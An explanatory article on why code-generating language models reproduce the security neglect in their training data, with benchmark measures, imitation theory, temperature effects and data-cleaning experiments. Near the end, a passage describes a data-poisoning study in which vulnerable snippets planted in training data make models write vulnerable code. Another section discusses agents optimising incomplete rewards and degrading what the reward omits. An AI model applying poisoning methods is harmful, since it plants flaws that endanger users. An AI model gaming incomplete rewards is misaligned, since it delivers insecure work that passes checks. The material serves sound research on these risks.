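# What happens to security, accessibility and honesty when models imitate data that neglected them

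## Working code and the properties that ordinary tests do not check

Language models learned to write code mainly by imitating code from people who were mostly trying to get something to work. People also want software to be secure, websites to be usable by blind visitors, and answers to include an honest "I don't know" when appropriate. The material that models imitate often lacks these properties. A model trained on it may copy the neglect, make it worse or overcome it, and later training may or may not restore what was missing.

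Security gives a compact example. Suppose a bank's website has to look up a customer's balance in a database that takes queries in the language SQL. A programmer working in Python could write the lookup in either of these ways:

```python
# pasting the username into the query
cur.execute("SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE username = '" + name + "'")

# leaving a placeholder for it
cur.execute("SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE username = ?", (name,))
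```

A tester types `alice`, and both versions fetch Alice's balance, so both pass. Then an attacker types `' OR TRUE; --` into the same box. In the pasted version the attacker's apostrophe closes the quotation early, and the database receives this:

```sql
SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE username = '' OR TRUE; --'
```

The condition now holds for every row, so the query selects every customer's balance. The two hyphens turn the leftover quotation mark into a comment. With the placeholder, the database looks for a customer whose name is literally `' OR TRUE; --` and finds nobody. The Python documentation includes this attack string and labels the pasted form "Never do this -- insecure!". According to OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit security group, the placeholder works because the programmer fixes all the SQL first and supplies the values afterwards,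 so the database can distinguish code from data.

Security people call this flaw SQL injection. It is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of the kinds of mistake that make software or hardware vulnerable, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* has 956 entries. One instance of a mistake in one product is called a vulnerability and goes on a separate list, CVE, as MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* describes. SQL injection has been well known for years. According to MITRE's *CWE-89*, a single attack string worked against a large number of web servers in 2008, and MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) still ranks SQL injection second.

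A functional test might have caught this flaw by luck, since a customer name like O'Reilly contains an apostrophe that would break the pasted query. Tests with ordinary names would miss some other weaknesses. In log injection (CWE-117), a program copies a user's text into its log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can forge entries. A test would reveal this only if its input included a line break, which ordinary usernames don't contain.

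### How a model learns to write code

The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes the stages of training a code model in order. The first stage, pre-training, is imitation training. The model reads a vast amount of text, including code from sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, and at every point predicts what the author wrote next. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model to make the author's actual continuation slightly more probable. After `username = ` in the lookup above, some authors pasted in the name and others typed a question mark. The procedure pushes the model towards both, more often towards the more common one, and doesn't mark either as a mistake.

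Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples that the developers chose, typically requests paired with good answers. It can teach a model to use placeholders if those answers use them.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own programs, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. The grader is often a set of functional tests, which give the two lookups the same score.

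The primary objective is whatever the data or the score mostly selects for, which for code means that the program works. Models now do this very well, and the same survey reports success rates above 95% on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. A secondary objective is a property that people also want but that the data seldom shows or the score seldom checks. It is secondary only in the training signal, and for the bank it matters more than the convenience of the lookup.

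### Why authors leave a property out

Password storage is an example of this among people. A careful programmer stores a scrambled version of each password (a salted hash), so that a thief who copies the database cannot read the passwords. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students a working day to add registration and login to a social network. They told half the students to store the passwords securely and said nothing about security to the other half, who stored them in plain text. Some students who understood security practices well failed to apply them, while some who knew very little wrote secure code.

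A second study brought the total to 40 students. None of the 20 who were not asked for security stored passwords securely, though two tried and gave up. Of the 20 who were asked, 12 achieved some level of security. Many of the students who had failed said they would have taken more care for a real employer. To check this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelancers for €100 or €200 each (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). The freelancers behaved much as the students had. Asking for security made a significant difference to the result, but the researchers detected no effect from doubling the pay.

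Developers can easily overlook insecure password storage because a login page works identically whether or not the passwords behind it are hashed, so neither the developer nor the client notices the omission. It has no immediate consequence for the developer, and it harms users only later, if someone steals the database. No test fails either, although the mock start-up, like real clients, accepted only submissions that worked. Some of the developers in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) believed they were following best practice while storing passwords insecurely.

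Code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it goes in, should catch some of this, but *Less is More* (2022) describes an experiment in which several developers missed a well-known, easily detected vulnerability. A good part of them found it once the experimenters told them there was one. The same paper calls the evidence on developers' attitudes to security inconclusive, and the neglect is certainly not total. In a study of 307 GitHub users that Naiakshina and colleagues cite, 162 stored credentials securely in tasks that were openly about security. So the base rate, the share of examples that have the property, depends heavily on the situation.

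None of these studies traced the participants' code into a training set, so we can only infer that the code models imitate resembles what the participants wrote. But every student who achieved secure storage did so by copying and pasting code from elsewhere, so secure examples were available, and the training data of a model trained on the same web would probably have included them too.

### Counting working and secure programs

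Researchers measure the neglect in a model's output by running functional tests and security tests on the same program. The functional tests check that the program does its job, and in the better benchmarks the security tests run it on an attack. In an invented example, a model writes one program for each of 100 tasks.

| | Passes security tests | Fails security tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 50 | 30 | 80 |
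| Does not work | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The functional pass rate is 80%. The joint pass rate, the share of tasks solved by code that passes both sets of tests, is 50%. The security gap is the functional rate minus the joint rate, or 30 percentage points. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that are insecure, which is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. The last two measures come from *Smarter, but Not Safer*, in which Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues used them to follow model families over successive releases.

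Of the 62 programs that pass the security tests, 12 do not work. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that a program may never reach the dangerous step if it returns a constant or silently omits the operation it was supposed to perform. The paper also cites work in which several apparent security improvements disappeared when researchers checked the same output for both security and correct function.

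The gap and the conditional vulnerability rate can move in opposite directions. Suppose a newer model solves 95 of the 100 tasks, 62 of them securely. Its gap has widened from 30 points to 33, but its conditional vulnerability rate has fallen from 37.5% to about 35%, and a user gets 12 more programs that are both working and secure. A journalist could accurately write either that security "fell further behind" or that it "improved". In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) therefore print the gap next to both pass rates. They found gaps of 13 to 28 points in the newest flagship models of seven families.

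A model gives different answers to the same request, so researchers usually draw many programs per task and report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k programs passes, which for n drawn programs of which c pass is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over the tasks. The same formula gives a joint pass rate if c counts only the programs that pass both sets of tests. De Moura and colleagues drew 100 programs for each task and report k = 1, which stands for the single answer a developer typically accepts, and k = 50, which is closer to asking whether the model can solve the task securely at all. The difference is large. A model that writes a secure solution one time in ten has a joint pass rate of 10% on that task at k = 1 and about 99.5% at k = 50. The meaning of the gap shifts as well: at k = 1 it is the share of programs that work but are insecure,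 and at higher k it is the share of tasks where the model found a working solution and no secure one.

Papers use several names for these quantities. The joint pass rate also appears as func-sec@k and sec-pass@k, and *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) reports a conditional measure that, at k = 1, is the share of working programs that are secure, or one minus the conditional vulnerability rate. A bigger problem is that papers also differ in how they decide whether a program is secure. *Task Vectors* relies on CodeQL, a static analyzer, which looks for flaws by reading code without running it. De Moura and colleagues and Cannavale and colleagues instead attack the running program. The choice of method can change the result severalfold. In one early benchmark that de Moura and colleagues cite, CodeQL found the targeted weakness in about 18% of the programs, while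 people reading the same programs found it in about 74%. Attacks test only for the weakness that the task was built around, and CWEval, the benchmark used in both studies that run them, covers 31 CWEs. A program that passes may still have other flaws or give wrong results on inputs that nobody tried.

### Four things that "decay" can mean

Suppose that 60% of the username lookups in a model's training data paste the name into the query and 40% use a placeholder. The base rate of the secure form, the placeholder, is then 40%.

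If the model uses a placeholder about 40% of the time on requests that do not mention security, it reproduces the base rate of neglect in its data, and strictly speaking nothing has decayed. If it uses one only 10% of the time, it exaggerates the neglect. At 70%, it uses placeholders more often than its data does, which would count as evidence against decay. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the model's rate with the rate in its data for the same kind of situation. Outsiders rarely have the training data for commercial models, so this comparison is hard to make. An overall average is not an adequate substitute, since lookups in beginners' tutorials and banking software may have very different base rates.

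Alternatively, the secure form may be so rare that the model never learns it. A low pass rate at k = 1 cannot establish this, because a model that exaggerates the neglect in its training data also has a low pass rate. Sampling more attempts and explicitly asking for secure code both help distinguish the two cases. The model that uses a placeholder one time in ten will almost certainly produce one within 50 attempts, and would probably use them more often if asked for secure code. A model that never learned the form will not produce it in either test. However, 50 failures do not prove that the model never learned the form, because a form with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt will be absent from all 50 about 60% of the time.

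*DualGauge* (2025), a benchmark that tests both properties together, concludes that current models know how to write secure code but don't apply that knowledge consistently. It argues in part that longer reasoning and specialization in code would have reliably helped if the models lacked the knowledge, and they did not. This argument seems weaker than the rest of the paper's case. Longer reasoning cannot supply knowledge that a model never got from training, so its failure to help reliably is at least as hard to explain if models have the knowledge and don't apply it as if they lack it.

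Finally, a model may learn a property and lose it in later training. Showing this requires comparing the same model on the same tasks before and after that training, whatever the base rate in the original data. For example, the model might use placeholders 40% of the time before a round of fine-tuning and 15% after. Cannavale and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can weaken a model's safety training. Secure coding might be lost in the same way, though safety training mostly concerns which requests a model refuses, and writing secure code is a different skill.

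Comparisons between successive releases are weaker evidence of loss, because a new release may differ from the old one in its data, its size and every stage of its training. It may also write different programs. De Moura and colleagues found that newer flagship models from three families did worse than older ones on a weakness that lets an attacker exhaust a computer's resources. When they read the code, they found that the older models had used a plain text search, while the newer ones accepted more elaborate search patterns from the user, which an attacker can make very slow to match. The older models' code did not need a precaution against such patterns, so the comparison does not show that the newer models had lost one.

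## What theory predicts about rarely shown properties

Imitation training on its own predicts that a model reproduces the base rate. Suppose that 30% of the authors who write a certain kind of database lookup use the placeholder, and the other 70% paste the name into the query. For each example, the training procedure charges the model the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to whatever the author wrote next. If the model gives the placeholder a probability of p, its average loss on these lookups is

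$$L(p) = -0.3\ln p - 0.7\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at p = 0.3. A model that gave the placeholder 50% because it is better practice would be a worse imitator, and training would push it back down.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general result that, if every author faces the same mix of requests, an imitator with unlimited data and capacity learns the average of the authors' habits. Because an average cannot exceed its largest value, a model that samples from this one writes secure code no more often than the most careful author does.

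Real models have limited capacity and write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but security is a property of the whole program, so it is not obvious that the match survives. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why it might in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one class of answers in situations where only 60% of the real answers fall in that class. Scaling down the probability of every answer in the class would lower the loss, and training would probably have found such a simple improvement. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They assume that training finds these adjustments, and have partial proofs that it does.

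Their experiments support this prediction. Across more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, nearly all models trained only by imitation, including small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Fine-tuning one of these models on example answers mostly preserved its calibration. Further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers did not, and calibration on mathematics was also worse when models reasoned at length before answering.

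The theorem allows outputs to be sorted into any classes, including "secure" and "insecure". But the argument requires the model to be able to roughly predict the class of its output before it starts writing, which is more plausible for a one-line lookup than for a long program. Even a calibrated model can also miss the base rate in particular situations, because errors in different situations can cancel out.

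### Temperature and majority votes

Developers often don't sample from a model's probabilities as they stand. They set a temperature T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. For a choice between two forms, the safe one's probability becomes

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

With p = 0.3 and T = 0.5, this is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. At a temperature of zero, the model always writes the most likely form, so it never writes the safe one.

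| Authors who write the safe form | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 100% |

Low temperature therefore makes neglect more common in a model's output than in its training data when most authors neglect the property, and less common when most don't. This matters in practice because, as *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes, code generation generally favors a low temperature.

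When the safe form has several wordings, a model at temperature zero may choose the unsafe form every time, even if most authors were careful. For example, if 40% of authors paste the name and the other 60% divide equally among three safe wordings, each safe wording has only 20%, so pasting is the most common single choice.

Experiments on temperature have had mixed results. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, tested eight older code models and found that the share of secure programs rose by an average of 38 percentage points between temperatures 0 and 1. Secure library calls that appeared in under 5% of the training data rose from 12.4% to 28.7% of the output. These increases match the table in direction but not quite in size. One model, CodeGen2 16B, went from 36% secure to 80%. If its likeliest program was insecure on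 64% of tasks, a choice between two forms would produce the safe one at most half the time on those tasks, so sampling could reach only 36 + 32 = 68%. The rest might come from safe code that can be written in several ways, or from noise, since each setting had only 81 programs.

*DeepGuard* (2026) found the reverse in a model tuned for security. Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.1 raised the model's joint pass rate by 11.77 points. We would expect this if tuning had already made the safe form the majority, but the lower temperature also produced more working code, which would raise the joint rate by itself.

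An older result from image recognition shows the same kind of exaggeration. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to label who is doing what in a photograph. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training pictures but 16% in the model's labels for new ones. The model output the highest-scoring labels for each picture, much like a language model at temperature zero. The share of men presumably didn't fall to 0% because a photograph usually gives some evidence of whether the cook is a man, while an ordinary coding request gives little evidence about the safe form. The imbalance grew by an average of 5 points across all activities, though it grew in fewer than half of them. In a second task about objects, it grew by an average of 3.6 points. Zhao and colleagues then forced the labels closer to the training proportions without retraining the models. This removed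 40% to 48% of the added imbalance with almost no loss of accuracy, so at least some of it could be undone when the model picks an output.

Majority votes can also make a model better than the people it imitates. Zhang and colleagues trained small chess models on the recorded games of players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature near zero, the first two models played at a level of about 1500, well above any player in their training data. The third did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to weak players blundering in different ways, which often leaves the good move the most popular. They found less variety in the moves of the third model's training games, and suggest that this is why the majority vote did not help that model.

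What a model writes depends on whether authors make the same mistake. Suppose only 40% of authors get something right. If the other 60% each go wrong in their own way, the right form is still the most common, and a model at temperature zero writes it every time, but if they all make the same mistake, the model writes that instead. Typing slips and miscounted loops probably tend to differ between authors. Pasting a name into a query tends to be a shared mistake because it is an obvious shortcut, just as all the students who had heard nothing about security stored passwords insecurely. A model should therefore avoid authors' functional errors more readily than their security errors, which would widen the security gap.

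A model can surpass the people who wrote its training data by averaging out their errors. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill denoising and distinguishes it from two other ways, skill selection and skill generalization. Zhang and colleagues prove that if each writer is expert in one area and guesses at random elsewhere, a model at low temperature outperforms all of them. Security specialists could help a model in this way, but only where the non-specialists' errors are scattered.

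### Many choices in one program

A program may contain many places where a single lapse makes it insecure. If it has ten, and the model gets each one right 95% of the time independently of the others, about 60% of its programs (0.95¹⁰) will be fully safe. Human authors with the same habits would also write safe programs about 60% of the time, so a model could score this low by imitating them without exaggerating their lapses.

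Low temperature helps here because the safe form is already the more likely option at each choice. A temperature of 0.5 raises its probability from 95% to 99.7%, and the share of safe programs to about 97%.

The choices are unlikely to be independent, however. In *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023), a model with 2 billion parameters used an undefined name in 26% of its completions when the code above already contained one, several times the comparison rate. About three quarters of the undefined names it wrote had no such error above them, so copying explains only part of the problem. If lapses cluster in the same programs, more programs have none. When each of ten choices is right 95% of the time, the share of safe programs can range from 50%, if no program has more than one lapse, to 95%, if every unsafe program has all ten lapses.

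### Forms too rare to learn

So far the model has learned the safe form but produced it too rarely; it might instead never learn it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, investigated this by mixing synthetic biographies into ordinary web text. Each biography gave an invented person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer in five sentences, whose order and wording changed each time the biography appeared. One person's birthplace does not help predict another's, so a model has to memorize each fact separately. The researchers could count the facts it had memorized by having it complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

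Researchers trained models with 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned) on 32 billion tokens, varying the share that came from biographies. Accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero at shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but reached 80% at 0.4. Models with 70 million parameters had a quarter as many people to learn. Their accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 0.25 and improved steadily only above 0.3.

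Longer training did not solve this at a share of 0.2. Gu and colleagues trained the larger model for 4 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 200 times, and the smaller one for 16 times as long, until it had seen each about 3,000 times. Accuracy was still near zero in both. In the smaller models, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew exponentially or faster as the share shrank.

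Their explanation compares the model to someone packing a knapsack. Capacity used for biographies is not available for web text, and the loss is lowest when capacity goes to whichever use reduces it more. Let r be the biographies' share of the data and p the chance that a biography example requires a particular fact. An extra unit of capacity lowers the total loss by rp if used for biographies, and by (1 − r) times the current slope of the web-text loss if used for web text. That slope is steep while the model is learning common words and grammar, and flattens as it learns subtler patterns. A small model runs out of capacity while web text still lowers the loss more, so it does best by ignoring the biographies. A larger model still has capacity left when web text stops lowering the loss more than biographies do. Because every fact lowers the loss by the same amount, they all become worth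 learning at once, which explains the jump.

The same reasoning predicts how the threshold moves with size. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as a constant plus AM^−α, its slope is proportional to M^−(α+1), and the minimum frequency at which a fact is worth storing is

$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

Gu and colleagues estimated from their loss curves an exponent α + 1 of about 1.28, and measured 1.15. At the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar trend in the released Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using the page views of Wikipedia articles as a rough guide to how often facts appear in training data.

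A common secure form should be far above the threshold for learning even if fewer than 30% of programmers use it. The 0.3 in the experiment is a share of all the training text, not of programmers in one situation, and it covers over a million separate people. Learning depends on how often each individual item appears. When Gu and colleagues removed half of the people and showed the rest more often, a 410-million-parameter model went from near zero to 37% accuracy. A placeholder is a single pattern that recurs in a huge number of files, so a model can store it once and use it everywhere.

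The biographies are a better comparison for the one safe option in an obscure library, or for a precaution that only a few specialized programs need. Gu and colleagues also found similar threshold jumps when models learned to calculate the slope of a line between two points, which is a procedure rather than a fact and so a little closer to a coding habit. They expect the jumps to be less sharp in real data, where some things are much easier to learn than others.

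Learning when authors use the safe form also requires capacity. A model without enough capacity to distinguish tutorials from banking software would use the safe form at the same average rate in both. A larger model should be better at making this distinction and at learning the rarest forms, but greater size does not change a low base rate that the model has already learned accurately.

### Working out who is writing

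The average over all authors is the best guess only if the preceding text gives no clue about which of them wrote it. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that good prediction requires a model to infer something about the author. To illustrate this, he generated an "encyclopedia" of 10,000 short documents. One third of its authors believed one set of statements, another third a different set, and the rest both, including the contradictions. He trained a small model on the documents without labeling their authors. Halfway through a document, a simple readout of the model's internal state identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When he set that state to the average for the first type, 89% of what the model generated expressed that type's beliefs.

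Suppose that 10% of programmers are careful and write the safe form 90% of the time, while the others write it 20% of the time. The overall rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27%. Now suppose the surrounding code contains a cue that careful programmers produce five times as often as the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the author is careful rises from 10% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%, and the model should write the safe form about 45% of the time. A second, independent cue of the same strength would raise that rate to 71%. At temperature zero, the model always picks the more likely form, so the first cue would have no effect and the second would make it write the safe form every time.

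The model's own output is also a cue. With these numbers, one safe choice should raise the chance that the next is safe to 43%, and one unsafe choice should lower it to 21%. This would produce the clustering of lapses described earlier.

Author inference therefore predicts that a model can do much better than its base rate, or worse, depending on the surrounding code. Early evidence came from GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code as programmers type. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues gave it a task with a risk of SQL injection, and 6 of its 25 programs were vulnerable. After they added a separate, secure database function to the file, none of its 18 programs were vulnerable, compared with 17 of 18 when the added function was itself vulnerable.

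Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that OpenAI's model Codex wrote more bugs when the preceding code contained subtle bugs than when it was clean, even though it was capable of better code. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that this gap grew with model size, although larger models made fewer errors overall. When bugs tend to follow bugs in the training data, a model that imitates the data more closely is more likely to add bugs to code that already has them.

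Current coding agents, which edit files and run commands over many steps, still behave this way. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed code from real C and C++ projects at places where a memory error was possible, and asked agents to fill it in. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the precaution against that error or lacked it. When the similar code lacked it, the share of solutions that compiled and withstood a known attack was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 91% to 42%. In a second set of 96 tasks, agents wrote a new web application next to finished ones that they did not need to consult, and the average difference was only 7.8 points.

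These results would also follow if models copied nearby patterns without inferring anything about the author. A model that inferred from nearby code that the programmer was careless should also write other kinds of weaknesses, but Sun and colleagues found only small changes when the nearby code had weaknesses that could not occur in the new task. In the Copilot experiment, 8 of 25 programs were vulnerable when the database password was read from the environment instead of written into the code, which is a sign of a careful programmer. Naming a well-known programmer as the author left 4 of 25 vulnerable, and naming Pearce left 11 of 24, though with so few programs these differences could easily be chance. Copying of specific patterns seems to explain more of this evidence than inference about the author does.

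Author inference may matter more for the assistants people actually use. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the hypothesis that later training assembles the assistant from fragments of many authors' characters, and that the assistant inherits whatever values those fragments contain. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support. It reports that internal directions corresponding to character traits form early in imitation training, and that pushing a model along them still changes its behavior after later training. Neither paper reports results on secure coding, but if the hypothesis is right, a developer could get more secure code by evoking an expert's character, provided that the training data associates expertise with secure habits and not just with working code.

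### Rewards that leave a property out

Reinforcement learning trains a model to raise a score instead of matching how often human authors did something. If the score doesn't measure security, the model has no direct reason to preserve it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a well-known theorem about such omissions. In it, a person values L attributes of the world, but the agent's reward includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so once these are fully used, having more of one attribute means having less of another.

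Their first theorem is that every omitted attribute ends at its minimum if the agent's optimization settles. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and score higher, so its optimization would not have settled.

Their example is a system that recommends content, where the four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The person values the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. In a simple version, no attribute can go below zero and all four start at 5, for a total value of 20. An agent rewarded only for the first two will raise each of them to about 7.1 and reduce the other two to zero. Its reward rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

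The second theorem gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. Any sufficiently extreme state of the world must be either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be closed and bounded for every u.) Complete optimization of the incomplete reward then eventually pushes the world's value to the person below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

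Several of these assumptions fail for code at least some of the time, most importantly the assumption of a trade-off. A placeholder takes no more effort than pasting in the name, and it handles O'Reilly correctly, so functional tests give a model no reason to abandon it and might even favor it slightly. Other precautions do involve a trade-off. A permission check, for example, takes extra code and can block a legitimate request if the model gets it wrong, so a model that leaves it out may pass more functional tests. The theorem therefore applies much more to precautions like permission checks than to those like placeholders.

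The theorem also assumes that more of a rewarded attribute always earns more reward. But functional tests have a maximum score, so a program that already passes them all gains nothing by dropping a precaution. Real training also stops short of full optimization. It starts from a model that has learned to imitate people and runs for a finite number of steps, so the model may keep roughly the habits it had when the tests score two versions of a program equally. Finally, the theorem fixes the limit on resources, whereas a more capable model may be able to write code that is both more functional and more secure than before.

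One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study is to forbid the agent to change anything that its reward omits. This guarantees that a higher reward means higher value, but it is difficult to enforce when nobody can list everything omitted. Another is to revise the reward as the situation changes, so that it always covers the attributes where a little more effort would add the most value. They prove that small steps under such a reward increase value, as long as the agent does not waste resources. For a model that already passes nearly every functional test, a little more effort would probably add the most value in security.

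## Experiments that change only the training data

If models reproduce the habits in their data, a model trained without insecure examples should write less insecure code. The most direct way to check is to train the same model twice and change only the examples. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) did this in *Quality In, Quality Out*, using 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, a public collection of open-source code. Each function came with its author's description of what it does. They ran Semgrep, a static analyzer, on all the functions with 686 rules, 582 for security and the rest for matters such as maintainability and good practice. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions and found syntax errors in another 0.84%.

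They then fine-tuned two copies of DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, one on all the functions and the other on only the 4.2 million that Semgrep had passed. Each copy wrote 551,641 new functions from descriptions held back from fine-tuning. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions from the model trained on everything and 2.16% of those from the model trained on cleaned data. The two models solved 51% and 50% of the HumanEval problems, respectively, so cleaning the data barely reduced the model's ability to write working code.

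Most of the flags had nothing to do with security. Improta and colleagues report the total number of issues and the percentage of each type, and multiplying the two gives approximate counts:

| Issues in the generated functions | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on all functions | Fine-tuned on cleaned functions | Effect of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 5,150 | 5,030 | 2,760 | −45% |
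| Maintainability | 27,830 | 47,880 | 13,760 | −71% |
| Best practice | 28,580 | 18,390 | 4,620 | −75% |
| Correctness | 1,120 | 1,880 | 1,280 | −32% |
| All types | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 | −69% |

Cleaning removed nearly half of the security issues, a large effect but clearly smaller than the headline figure. One possible reason is that the researchers deleted insecure functions without replacing them with secure versions. Where most authors had written the insecure form, deletion left few examples of that situation, and the model had to rely on its earlier training. That training covered 2 trillion tokens, mostly code, which Improta and colleagues could neither inspect nor clean in the case of DeepSeek-Coder. Some descriptions may also have called for the flagged operation. The most common security flag in the training set was for loading data in an unsafe way (CWE-502), which is hard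 to avoid in a function meant to load a file in a dangerous format.

The fine-tuning data is public, so we can also compare its rate of neglect with the rate in the model's output. About 20% of the flagged training functions had a security issue, or 1% of all training functions. The model trained on all the data produced security issues in at most about 1% of its functions, even excluding those with syntax errors. The descriptions for both came from the same collection, so the situations were similar on average. By this measure, the model reproduced the neglect of security in its data without exaggerating it. It did exaggerate poor maintainability, mostly through two faults that were rare in the human code: method calls without their parentheses, and if-statements whose branches all do the same thing.

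The main weakness of the study is that Semgrep both cleaned the training data and graded the output. A model could learn to avoid the patterns Semgrep recognizes and write the same weaknesses in another form, and its score would still improve. Improta and colleagues checked 400 flags by hand and judged 97.75% of them correct, so false alarms were rare, but this check does not measure how many weaknesses Semgrep missed. Even a correct flag may not matter much. In one of their examples, the model trained on all the data used MD5, a hash function that attackers can defeat, while the model trained on cleaned data used the stronger SHA-256. But the code only hashes vehicle listing numbers, where a weak hash may do no harm.

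The researchers also tested whether code worked using HumanEval but tested security on a different set of functions, so the study did not measure how often the same code was both working and secure. It provides good evidence that cleaning the data changes how often a model writes certain patterns, but weaker evidence about whether the resulting programs would withstand an attack.

### The base rate among functions that involve security

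Only 1% of the training functions have a flagged security issue, yet de Moura and colleagues found security gaps of at least 13 percentage points in the newest flagship models.

The two figures have different denominators. Most functions involve no security decision at all. A function that sorts a list or converts a temperature cannot contain SQL injection, so it counts as secure whatever its author's habits are. Security benchmarks leave such functions out and use only tasks in which the programmer could introduce a particular weakness. Let s be the share of functions that involve a security decision, and b the base rate of the secure choice among those functions. Then

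$$\text{share of all functions with a security issue} = s\,(1-b).$$

A 1% overall rate means authors get half of their security decisions wrong if 2% of functions involve one, but only a tenth wrong if 10% do. Improta and colleagues' figures fit either case, because Semgrep reports queries that paste in a name but does not count those that use a placeholder. Finding b for database lookups would require counting both. If Semgrep missed some weaknesses, the true rate of neglect would be higher.

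A model that imitates its data should fail a security benchmark at a rate close to 1 − b, which could be many times the overall rate. So a low overall rate is no reason to expect secure output, and a high failure rate on a benchmark does not show that the model has amplified the neglect in its data.

The same reasoning changes how we should read an experiment on data poisoning, in which an attacker slips bad examples into a training set. For *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023) assembled 823 short Python snippets with descriptions. For 255 of them, they had both a vulnerable and a secure version that fit the same description. These 255 fell into three groups: unsafe handling of user input, insecure configuration, and weak protection of data. The researchers started with only secure versions in the training set, then replaced 5 to 40 of them with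 vulnerable versions from a single group. They trained three models on each mixture, gave them 100 new descriptions likely to lead to these weaknesses, and read every answer.

When the training set contained no vulnerable examples, none of the models wrote vulnerable code. With 20 vulnerable examples, or 2.9% of the training set, the two models pretrained on large amounts of code wrote vulnerable answers to 12% to 41% of the relevant descriptions, and a model trained from scratch did so for 6% to 9%. With 40, just under 6% of the training set, the highest rate reached 81%, which Cotroneo and colleagues note is more than thirteen times the share of vulnerable examples in the training set.

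But 6% is a share of the whole training set. The configuration and data-protection groups had 73 snippets each, and if the 33 test items for each group came from those snippets, only about 40 were left for training. Twenty vulnerable examples would then be about half of a group's training examples, and 40 would be nearly all of them. With 20, the two pre-trained models wrote vulnerable code for 27% to 36% of the descriptions in these groups, which is less than the vulnerable share of the group's training examples. In the user-input group, 20 examples were about 27% of the total, and one model's rate was lower than that (12%) while the other's was higher (41%).

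The experiment is therefore little evidence that a few bad examples have an outsized effect. They had a large effect here because there were few good examples of the same kind to offset them. But the lower rates do not show that the models tended towards secure code, because answers that do not work can count as free of vulnerabilities. The researchers judged correctness by comparing the text of each answer with a reference solution, not by running the code. The individual percentages are also rough, because each group had only 33 or 34 test items.

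Replacing insecure examples would probably work better than deleting them, because it also gives the model more secure examples to learn from. Cotroneo and colleagues kept the description and replaced the vulnerable snippet with a secure one, and their unpoisoned models wrote no vulnerable code. When Improta and colleagues deleted the insecure functions, more than half of the security issues remained. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm that replacement works better.

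### How much evidence there is

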